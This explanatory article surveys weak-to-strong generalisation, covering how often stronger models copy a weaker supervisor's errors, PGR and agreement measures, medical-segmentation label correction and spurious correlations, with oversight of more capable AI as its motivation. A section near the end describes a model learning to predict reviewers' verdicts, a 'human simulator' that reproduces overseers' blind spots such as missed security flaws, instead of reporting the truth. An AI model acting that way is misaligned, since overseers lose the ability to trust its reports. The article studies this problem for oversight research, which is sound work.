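# Weak-to-strong generalisation: whether a stronger model inherits a weaker labeller's systematic errors

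## Training on labels from a weaker model, and the kinds of label error

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model to become more accurate than the weaker model that supplied its training labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a reply to a question, or the outline of a kidney for a scan. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), anticipating that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and that the labels they give will contain mistakes. Researchers do not yet know which of those mistakes the stronger model copies, or whether light correction by experts removes the mistakes that recur or only the ones a reviewer can see.

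Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with about half a billion parameters, to teach Qwen 3-4B-Base, which has about four billion. One task was to choose the better of two chat replies. According to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the small model trains on one part of the data and then labels a separate part, and the large model learns from those labels.

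In medical imaging, *TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2022) also trained a network on an earlier network's labels, but people corrected those labels first. The team wanted outlines of 104 organs, bones, muscles and vessels in 1,204 CT scans, too many to draw by hand. They outlined five patients first, starting from the output of public models where any existed, and trained a preliminary network on those outlines. Annotators supervised by two physicians then corrected that network's outlines for further patients. The team retrained the network after 5, 20 and 100 patients, ran it on the whole collection, corrected the outlines again where needed, and trained a new network from scratch on the corrected set.

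### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns and colleagues compare three models on one task. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) and let it label examples it has not seen. This is the weak supervisor. A large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels, is the student. Another copy of the large model gets the correct labels instead, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model can do on the task. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

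PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. On the chat-reply task, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then found methods that reached 0.97, though one of these gave no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

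PGR can only be measured in experiments, because it requires correct labels both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Nobody will have those labels for the tasks that motivate the research.

PGR also doesn't show which errors the student makes. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. The student might repeat 25 of the supervisor's errors and make no others, or it might repeat only 10 and add 15 of its own. With a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 0.5 in both cases, but the first student agrees with the supervisor on 85 questions and the second on 55. For this reason, Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor agree, with a separate count for the questions the supervisor got wrong.

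### Why a student might copy, and why it might not

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the mismatch between its outputs and the labels, so where a label is wrong, the model scores better by giving the wrong answer. One would therefore naively expect the student to copy its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues accept this for the limiting case of infinite training data, where a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR of zero.

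Actual training stops far short of that limit, and the student does not start from nothing. A large language model may already represent whether an answer is true before anyone fine-tunes it. For example, if it can write complicated code, it plausibly also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The student could learn to judge whether an answer is correct, or to predict whether the small model would call it correct. The second rule fits the labels better, but the first also fits most of them and may be much easier to learn from where the student begins. Which rule a student learns is an empirical question. The students in OpenAI's 2023 experiments fell between the two, beating their supervisors in nearly every setting while repeating many of their mistakes.

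*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three conditions from earlier theoretical work under which a student can outperform its teacher: strictly greater capacity than the teacher, heavier or differently structured regularisation (a constraint that keeps the fit simple), and training that stops before the student has fully learned the teacher's errors. The paper also cites experiments on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's gain even when the capacity gap was large, which is consistent with the infinite-data argument.

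### Random and systematic error

A labelling error is systematic if it recurs on inputs of the same kind, which makes it predictable from the input, and random if nobody could predict it from the input. Two labellers can be equally accurate even if one makes only random errors and the other only systematic ones.

For example, two labellers might each mark the same 1,000 answers, all of them correct and 200 of them long. The first has a 20% chance of marking any answer wrong, whatever it contains. The second marks every long answer wrong and every short answer right. Each makes about 200 errors.

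A student of the first labeller is trained on data in which roughly 160 of the 200 long answers and roughly 640 of the 800 short ones are marked right. Nothing in the text separates the mislabelled fifth from the rest, so the best prediction for either kind of answer is "right", and the student can be free of error even though its labels were not. The errors average out quickly, with false labels outnumbering true ones in about 6% of groups of five similar answers and about one in 2,700 groups of 25. This works only if fewer than half the labels are flipped, and a large student that sees the same examples many times can still memorise individual flips. A student of the second labeller is trained on data in which all 200 long answers are marked wrong. The rule "long answers are wrong" fits every one of those labels, and would fit another 10,000 from the same labeller. The student's prior representation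 of correctness could still keep it from learning the rule, but nothing in the labels would.

In medical imaging, Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018), in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, draw a similar distinction by asking whether the expert would repeat the error when labelling the image again. A trembling hand produces what they call unbiased error, provided it trembles equally at all features. A mistaken idea of where an organ ends produces biased error. They suspected that a network would learn the expert's bias, but their experiments with distorted masks did not test this. Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization*, cite earlier work that also suggests consistent differences between human raters cause more trouble than random slips. Some of these differences are not mistakes. In their example, a hospital that counts multiple sclerosis lesions marks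 more and smaller ones than a hospital that measures lesion volume, and each set of labels suits its purpose.

Asking the labeller again no longer separates systematic errors from random ones when the labeller is a fixed network with no randomness in its output. It gives the same answer every time, so all of its errors are repeatable, and anyone who can run it again can predict them. The student can't run the labeller and has only its own representation of the input, in which some of the labeller's errors may have no simple description. For example, a small model might fail on certain sentences because of how it splits rare words into fragments. If a larger model splits words differently, those failures may look random in its representation, and it will tend to average them away. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that the student inherits the components of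 the labeller's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

Whether an error behaves as systematic depends on the student as well as the labeller. Even so, Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors vary with the input and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. According to recent theory summarised in *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

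### Masks, corrections and visible errors

An error is visible if a reviewer can recognise it from the input and the proposed label alone, without an independent reference (labels that someone made without seeing the model's output). A reply that contradicts itself contains a visible error. A plausible but false date is a hidden error unless the reviewer happens to know the correct one. Both systematic and random errors can be visible or hidden, so whether an expert can remove an error is a separate question from whether it recurs.

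In image segmentation, the label is a mask that marks which pixels of an image, or voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of a scan, belong to a structure such as a liver or a tumour. A pre-segmentation is a mask that a model draws and an expert then corrects by editing it, rather than drawing a new one from scratch. Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Correction for Generalist Medical Image Segmentation* that clinical workflows that take measurements from scans routinely begin with an automatic mask, which people then review.

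Correcting a model's labels can save experts time. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merlin Plus*, had radiologists correct a network's tumour masks in CT scans and retrained the network on the corrected masks over three cycles. In a timed comparison on 20 scans, this cut a radiologist's time from 16 minutes to 3 for scans with only small tumours, and from 52 minutes to 18 for scans with larger tumours.

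Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, distinguishes between using a reviewer's correction to repair a segmentation mask and using it to train a model that will draw later masks. The same correction may do both, but a better mask for one patient is not evidence that the model will do better on the next. Reviewers also miss some errors, and any error they leave in place enters the next round of training as an expert-approved label.

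The usual measure of agreement between two masks is the Dice score, which is twice the area or volume they share divided by the sum of their two areas or volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Two masks of 100 voxels each with 80 in common score 160/200, or 0.8. The score is a poor guide to systematic error because the same border error lowers it more for small objects, and it doesn't show whether the border is too far out or too far in. If a network draws every border 1 mm too far out, a spherical tumour of 10 mm radius scores about 0.86 against the true outline, while a spherical organ of 50 mm radius scores about 0.97. A Dice score is also only as reliable as its reference mask. Wasserthal and colleagues report 0.943 for their final network, measured against masks that annotators had corrected from a network's proposals.

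How easily a reviewer can spot a labelling error depends on the structure and the view. In one example from Heller and colleagues, an expert had outlined a pancreas slice by slice, and the inconsistency between slices was obvious only in a cross-section from the side. Tumours can be even harder to check. For the nine tumour types in *Merlin Plus*, masks by two radiologists overlapped with an average Dice score of only 0.53, against a median of 0.86 that other researchers had reported for pancreatic tumours. When radiologists disagree that much, a reviewer probably can't confidently reject a somewhat misplaced border. Nichyporuk and colleagues argue that absolute ground truth for lesions is unobtainable, partly because diseased tissue shades gradually into healthy tissue.

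### Who labels, who corrects and who learns

The two fields fill the roles differently, and the oversight problem differs from both.

| Role | Language-model experiments | Organ and tumour outlines | Oversight of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | a small model | an earlier network | people, or a weaker model |
| Corrector | usually nobody | radiologists or supervised annotators | people |
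| Student | a larger model | a new or retrained network | a model more capable than its overseers |

In segmentation, the person correcting the labels is usually more reliable than either the model that produced them or the model trained on them. For *VIBESegmentator*, a tool that outlines structures in MRI scans of the torso, three radiologists with two to three years of experience corrected the initial masks, supervised by a senior colleague with 22 years. The student need not be a stronger kind of model than the labeller. In the *TotalSegmentator* project both were nnU-Nets, a standard segmentation network, and the last one's advantage over its predecessors was more and better-corrected data. Evidence from segmentation is therefore more directly relevant to what a good corrector catches and misses than to a gap in capability between labeller and student. However, Bassi and colleagues note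 that some AI models already detect early tumours better than humans do, and in those cases a reviewer could delete a true finding.

Humans who oversee advanced AI will be less capable than the models they supervise. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge to be safe or faithful to the user's wishes. Their experiments use a small model in place of the human, and they name two reasons this setup may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human errors could be far easier to copy than a small model's errors. Second, today's student models were trained on a great deal of human text that already contains good answers to the test tasks. Abilities beyond the human level may have no such examples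 in the training text, and so may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

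## How often a strong language model copies its supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues published the founding experiment in December 2023. They used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which were trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. The models shared GPT-4's general design and training text but differed in size, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The largest student was GPT-4, so the results describe models that later systems have overtaken.

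The researchers paired supervisors and students of many sizes on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled by its supervisor and was then tested on 5,000 new ones. In reward modelling, which developers use to train assistants, the model had to predict which of two chat replies a person would prefer. The comparisons came from OpenAI's ChatGPT data.

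### How much of the gap students recovered

Students fine-tuned on the weak labels, without any technique to discourage copying, beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | above 0.2 even across very wide gaps; often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
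| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 across some small gaps | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | little change |

Some chess students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The base models had seen chess games in their original training and could already solve some puzzles, but training on labels from a much weaker supervisor made them worse at solving them. PGR doesn't reveal this decline because it measures the student against its supervisor, not against the same model before fine-tuning.

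Later work with open models supports the finding that students usually beat their supervisors. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. PGR was above 0 on 21 of 25 datasets, and on the other four all the models were near perfect. The standard setup included a confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, so this was not an exact replication of plain fine-tuning.

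The size of the gain varies a lot more. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models write out answers to maths problems. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, plain training gave a PGR of 0.07 when Llama 3 8B taught Llama 3 70B, and 0.51 when DeepSeek 7B taught DeepSeek 67B. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 0.36 and 0.66. Shi and colleagues blame the shortfall on overfitting to wrong answers. However, their accuracies imply that the gap between supervisor and ceiling on GSM8K was only about 5.6 points for the Llama pair, compared with about 27 for the DeepSeek pair. With such a narrow gap, a PGR of 0.07 is a gain of less than half a point, or about five of the test's 1,319 questions, so a few lucky answers could have changed the PGR substantially.

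Wen and colleagues tried to build tests that a model could not pass by memory or by exploiting superficial patterns. Most earlier methods they tested reached a PGR of only about 0.2, both on checking maths answers and code and on choosing between chat replies. That is closer to OpenAI's result for reward modelling than for language classification, which suggests that the familiar public datasets overstate how well these methods work.

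### Agreement and copied mistakes

None of those three later studies reports which mistakes the students repeated. In the 2023 experiments, students of every size agreed with their supervisors at high rates on all three kinds of task, and these rates were often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy.

Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is impossible unless the two share some mistakes. Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80. Even if the student agrees on all 70 correct answers, it must also agree on at least 10 wrong ones. On a two-answer task, the student's own accuracy settles the exact number. If the student is right on 76 questions, the counts have to be these:

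| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student gives the same answer | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| Student gives the other answer | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The student is right in the 63 cases where both are right and in the 13 where it departs from a wrong answer. It has repeated 17 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes and added 7 of its own. In general, for two-answer tasks:

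repeated mistakes = (agreement + supervisor's errors − student's accuracy) / 2

In this example, the student repeats (80 + 30 − 76) / 2 = 17 of its supervisor's 30 mistakes, which is more than half. With a ceiling of 90%, it would still have a respectable PGR of 0.3.

On the questions the supervisor got wrong, a perfect imitator would agree with it 100% of the time, a student that always answered correctly would never agree with it, and one that guessed between two answers would agree about 50% of the time. Burns and colleagues plotted their results on these questions across model sizes but didn't give a single rate of copying, so the clearest numbers come from later work.

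### Copying or shared difficulty

A student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it. Some questions are misleading or simply hard, and the student might have got them wrong whatever labels it was trained on. The ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, provides a check. If it also makes the supervisor's mistake, the weak labels aren't needed to explain the student's error.

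*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes this comparison. It paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language datasets from the OpenAI study. For each pair, it split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of the mistakes that the same model could have avoided with better labels. When both were wrong, the student was right about 10% of the time.

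The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes the student repeated in all. The supervisors were right on about 79% of questions, the ceiling models on 86%, and at least one of the two on 89%. Per 100 test questions, this gives:

| Questions the supervisor got wrong | Number | Repeated by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling model right | about 10 | about 3 |
| Ceiling model also wrong | about 11 | about 10 |
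| All | about 21 | about 13 |

By this estimate the students repeated about 60% of their supervisors' mistakes. But the ceiling models made about half of the same mistakes without training on the supervisors' labels. Most of the agreement on mistakes in this experiment probably arose because the same questions were hard for both models, so agreement alone would have greatly overstated the copying. The 28% also likely includes some chance errors, because about 10% of the answers changed when the researchers retrained models on a different random half of the correct labels.

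Copying could also be worse elsewhere, because the training used the confidence loss, which is meant to reduce it. The researchers also dropped some weaker supervisors from the analysis because these supervisors had made the students less accurate than before on some tasks, so the averages leave out the cases where copying did the most harm.

The students copied more on the questions they had trained on. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the students were right on only 56% of training questions, against 71.9% of new ones. A student can thus fit many wrong labels in its training data without repeating those errors on new inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a theoretical account of this pattern, known as benign overfitting, in which the student still generalises better than the supervisor. Estimates of copying based on the training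 examples will therefore probably be too high.

Imitation also helped the students. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, compared with about 10% where both were wrong. The small models evidently contained some knowledge that the large ones lacked, and the students learned it along with the mistakes. Consistent with this, students improved most on tasks where they and their supervisors had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the students' improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

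### Copying during training

Burns and colleagues also tracked students' accuracy against the correct answers during training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically rose throughout when student and supervisor were close in size. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the student had completed one epoch (one pass through the training data).

Overfitting usually means that a model memorises individual training examples, often after seeing them many times. These students had not yet seen any example twice, so they must have been learning a more general tendency to answer as the supervisor would. That tendency carried over to the test questions and made their answers worse.

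One way to measure the damage is to stop training when accuracy against the correct answers peaks. This raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Both figures may be slightly too high, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements partly selects for luck. Stopping at the peak isn't usable in practice, because finding it requires the correct labels that the supervisor was supposed to replace.

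A developer without correct labels could instead set aside some of the weak labels and stop training when the student predicts them best. On the language tasks, this captured only about a third of the benefit. The held-out labels contain the supervisor's usual mistakes, so a student that copies those mistakes scores higher. The test can show whether the student has memorised particular examples, but it does not reliably show whether the student has learned the supervisor's systematic errors.

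In the distillation experiments mentioned earlier, from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students learned from 8 billion to 512 billion teacher-labelled tokens (words or word fragments). With enough tokens, a larger student's prediction error rose again until it matched the teacher's, eliminating the student's gain.

More labels can also help, though. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student network trained on 75 weak labels fitted all of them perfectly but did no better than its supervisor on new data. With 2,000 labels, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it beat the supervisor early in training, then got worse as training continued. A small set of labels may not be enough to teach the task, while many labels and long training give the student time to learn the supervisor's mistakes as well.

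A student model that repeats a mistake may still have the information needed to avoid it. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a base model that had seen no weak labels and 78% on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. The probe on the weakly trained student was also clearly more accurate than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity, even though its output still contained many of the supervisor's errors.

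### Whether larger students really copy less

In their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisors, and that the drop was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising because a larger student has more capacity to fit the labels and trains on the same objective. The trend appeared in both the final answers and the predicted probabilities. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when the fine-tuning data is limited.

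This is compatible with the overfitting result, in which accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. A large student knows more correct answers that it can unlearn, so its accuracy can fall further, but it can still end training with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small student.

It is less clear that large students resist imitation itself. On a two-answer task, a student that gets a question wrong must agree with a wrong supervisor, so the rate at which it repeats the supervisor's mistakes is just its error rate on those questions. Larger models know more, so that error rate would probably fall with size even if weak labels influenced large and small models equally. Comparing each student with a ceiling model of its own size would separate the two explanations. If the ceiling model's error rate on the same questions falls just as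 fast, the trend reflects knowledge and is weak evidence about copying. The published agreement curves don't include that comparison.

Copying the supervisor less does not always make a student more accurate. In chess, larger students too agreed less with their supervisors, but PGR also fell, and with the smallest supervisors accuracy hardly changed. A chess position offers many wrong moves, so a student that stops copying its supervisor's bad move can still play a different bad one. In another test, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels. The students became worse at imitating the supervisor, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

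The open-model experiments don't settle whether larger students copy fewer mistakes. EleutherAI used a single pair of models. The students in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* were all about the same size, and Shi and colleagues reported accuracy but not agreement with the supervisor. The evidence that larger students copy fewer mistakes therefore still comes from one family of models from one company.

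*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varies the size of both models, but in pretraining, where the student has no existing knowledge to rely on. Teachers and students each trained on 50 billion tokens. Learning from a smaller teacher still helped with unfamiliar kinds of text and with later tasks. On text like the training data, it helped larger students less, and the 8-billion-parameter student got worse with every smaller teacher. These results are a reason not to assume that size protects a student in every kind of training, although they don't measure copied mistakes.

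There is also some evidence that models are becoming more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and after accounting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. If that continues, future supervisors and students may share more errors before weak-to-strong training begins, leaving fewer of the supervisor's mistakes that the student can correct.

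### When the supervisor is a person

Burns and colleagues' first reservation, that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, matters especially for the trend with model size. Nobody had trained the GPT-4 models to predict what a smaller model would say, and the larger ones may have had no convenient internal representation of a small model's errors. But the models had trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so with human labels the trend could reverse, and larger students might copy more. The researchers proposed checking this by having people with limited knowledge, such as third graders, label data for the strongest available models.

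The second reservation is that the students had probably met some of the answers before. GPT-4's training text almost certainly contained simple science questions like those in one of the test datasets. It also included chess games by fairly strong players, rated 1800 or higher. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in a prompt as with full fine-tuning, so the relevant knowledge was evidently easy to bring out.

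One experiment in the same paper suggests that earlier exposure to answers does not explain the whole effect. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and the students were DINO models, which had learned from images without labels and so could not have been recalling answers. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly. The stronger DINO model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct ones, a PGR of about 0.42. But the researchers left the DINO network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, which gave the student less freedom to learn AlexNet's mistakes than full fine-tuning would have. The errors also came from a neural network rather than a person, so the experiment does not address the concern about human supervisors.

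## How the pattern of the errors affects what is copied

The students in the OpenAI experiments were trained on labels containing the mistakes that small language models make. People may make other kinds of mistakes, so Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors whose errors they could choose. They suspected that accuracy alone would not predict how well a student generalises. They expected that, of two students that know a task equally well, the one better at imitating the supervisor would end up less accurate.

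### Errors the student can reproduce exactly

The simplest experiment used linear classifiers, which answer yes or no based on a weighted sum of their input numbers. These numbers, or features, came from the internal activity of a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family as it read science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, while the students could use all of them. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels, and the students trained on the supervisors' answers to 13,000 others.

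A student like this can imitate its supervisor perfectly by adopting the supervisor's weights and setting its other weights to zero. The students came close to doing so. They hardly improved on their supervisors and agreed with them considerably more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

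The researchers then flipped some correct labels at random, until the labels were exactly as accurate as each supervisor's had been (57.6% to 84.5%). No combination of features could predict the flips. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels.

A third experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding varying amounts of random noise to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was right about 80% of the time. The students were still right roughly 80% of the time, having averaged away the noise but kept the supervisor's own errors.

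This result shows how PGR can be misleading. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, their accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. A student that gets back to 80% is 6 points more accurate than its labels, and with a ceiling of 90% its PGR is almost 0.4, even if it has not corrected a single systematic error. Human labellers make careless mistakes as well as systematic errors, so part of any gain over human labels could come from removing the careless mistakes.

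These linear students are an extreme case because they shared their supervisors' features and had no information about the correct answers before training. The outcome fits Li and Cai's principle that a student inherits the errors it can represent. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) likewise warns that a student trained to match a teacher with systematic errors will inherit them. A pretrained language model might avoid these errors, since it may already represent the correct answer.

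### Equal accuracy, different patterns

To test this with language models, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each of three language datasets. They started from correct labels and flipped just enough to match a real weak model's error rate, so the sets differed only in which labels were flipped.

| Labels flipped | What a student would have to learn to copy the errors |
|---|---|
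| Random questions | nothing general; it would have to memorise each one |
| The longest prompts | to reverse its answer when the prompt is long |
| The shortest prompts | to reverse its answer when the prompt is short |
| Questions on which the ceiling model was least confident | to reverse its answer on borderline cases |
| Questions the ceiling model got right most confidently | to reverse its answer where the truth is clearest to it |

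They compared these with the weak model's own labels. PGR varied widely between sets of labels within a dataset. The supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling were the same for every set, so the differences had to come from the student's accuracy.

For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, they can average out, and the student could approach the ceiling, for a PGR near 1. If the errors fall on the 300 longest prompts, the student can fit all 1,000 labels by answering short prompts correctly and reversing its answer to long ones. It then repeats every error and has a PGR of 0. The student must be able to work out the right answers to follow that rule, so the copied errors don't show that it lacks this ability.

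Students also learned some patterns of error faster than others. The researchers followed each student through two passes over the data and measured its agreement with the supervisor separately on questions the supervisor got right and wrong. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often generalised well at first and picked up the errors later. Students learned the errors much faster when these were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, generalisation often improved throughout, as students learned the task without learning the errors.

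Real weak models' errors therefore seem easier to learn than noise but harder to learn than a rule about length. Stopping training early works only if the student learns the task before it learns the errors, so a simple bias, such as "long answers are bad", leaves the least time to stop.

Random errors are also the least realistic. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors from which a student will generalise well, but that human errors are unlikely to be of that kind. Success against random label flips alone is little reason to trust a training method against a consistent human misjudgement.

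One natural pattern is for a labeller to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Discarding the hard questions and training only on the reliable labels does not always solve this. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. On the hardest puzzles, these models did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, although including harder ones generally helped. A student can therefore fail on hard questions because its training did not cover them, even if it has copied no errors.

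### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the weak label to every prompt: "I think this is {weak label}. What do you think?" The blank contained "correct" or "incorrect", depending on the supervisor's prediction, so the student only had to repeat that word to match its training label.

| Training | Average PGR originally | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
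|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The added sentence eliminated almost all the gain from plain fine-tuning, even though the students had the same pretrained knowledge as before and learned from labels of the same quality. Pretrained knowledge of the right answer evidently does not prevent a student from copying the labeller's errors when copying is easier.

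The confidence loss did somewhat better, with clear gains on several tasks. But results varied a lot, and the stated uncertainty of 0.108 is more than twice the average PGR. A method that recovered most of the performance gap when the supervisor was a small model making natural errors recovered very little when the student could read off the supervisor's answer.

The sentence also appeared in the test prompts, so a student that always copied it would get exactly the same score as its supervisor. The experiment therefore can't show whether a student has lost the ability to judge for itself or still has it but doesn't need to use it. Removing the sentence from the test prompts could settle this, but Burns and colleagues do not report doing so.

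### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

People don't usually write their verdict into the question, but a sufficiently capable model might be able to predict it. This possibility is central to what Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. An honest model in this sense reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. They worry that a model will instead learn to be a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude.

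Suppose people label programs written by an AI system as safe or unsafe, and they consistently miss one subtle kind of security flaw. A model that predicts their verdicts will match the labels better than a model that correctly reports whether each program is safe, because the correct answer differs from the label wherever people missed the flaw. More labels from the same people would further favour the model that predicts their verdicts.

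Letting those reviewers correct their labels might not help either. They would fix typing mistakes and flaws they had missed through haste, but they would leave labels that reflect their own mistaken beliefs. The corrected labels would be more accurate and would also match the reviewers' beliefs more closely, so a model that predicts those beliefs would fit the labels even better.

As with a small model's labels, what the stronger model copies depends largely on which rule is easier to learn. One reason for optimism is Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", concepts that should be comparatively easy to draw out. If safety or truth is such a concept, a few imperfect labels might be enough to draw it out. To simulate a reviewer instead, the model would also need to work out what the reviewer knows and is likely to overlook.

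Future models may well be good at predicting a human judge's verdicts, and Burns and colleagues explicitly state that their approach assumes the relevant concepts are natural to future models. Their label-in-prompt experiment shows what could happen if that assumption fails and the judge's opinion is much easier to predict than the truth. It is still unknown how easily future models will be able to predict a human verdict that nobody has written down.

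### Supervisors that rely on a misleading feature

The shortcuts that ordinary classifiers learn fall between a rule about prompt length and a full simulation of a person. Cows often appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can score well on typical photographs by using the background. It will then tend to misjudge a cow in a desert. The background is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Pictures that break the usual pattern are called the minority group.

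Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether a student picks up such a shortcut from its supervisor. They varied the minority group's share both in the correctly labelled pictures that train the supervisor and in the unlabelled pictures that the supervisor then labels for the student. A share of 0.5 means that typical and atypical pictures are equally common.

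They used four image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Minority share in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | water bird or land bird | water or land in the background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | young or old face | gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | nine kinds of object | background typical of one kind | 0% |

Supervisors and students came from five pretrained vision models, which gave ten pairs per dataset. The researchers left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only the final classifier. They tested the resulting models on balanced images and, for every dataset except ImageNet-9, also measured each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

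When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, giving the student more atypical pictures increased its gain over the supervisor in 36 of the 40 pairs, and its gain in the worst group in 29 of 30. This is to be expected, because the supervisor had seen enough atypical pictures to label them reasonably well.

When supervisors were trained on the original imbalanced data, students improved on them, on average, if the students' own pictures were just as imbalanced. Balancing the students' pictures by raising the minority share to 0.5 reduced this gain in 32 of 40 pairs and the worst-group gain in 22 of 30. This is probably because a biased supervisor labels atypical pictures badly, so a balanced set contains many more wrong labels.

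Their theory also predicts this. For large samples, it says that a student with enough supervisor-labelled examples always improves when the two minority shares are equal, and that the gain tends to shrink as they move apart. In the simplest case, the two models represent the misleading feature in unrelated ways. On a balanced test, the extra error due to that feature is then proportional to

- for the supervisor: (0.5 − supervisor's minority share)²
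- for the student: (student's minority share − supervisor's minority share)²

If both shares are 0.05, the supervisor's term is about 0.2 and the student's is zero. If the student's pictures are perfectly balanced instead, its term is also about 0.2, so it has no advantage on this part of the error. The student can also do worse than its supervisor. With shares of 0.4 for the supervisor and 0.1 for the student, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09. In that case, if the two groups look different enough, the student will be less accurate overall, however many labels it gets.

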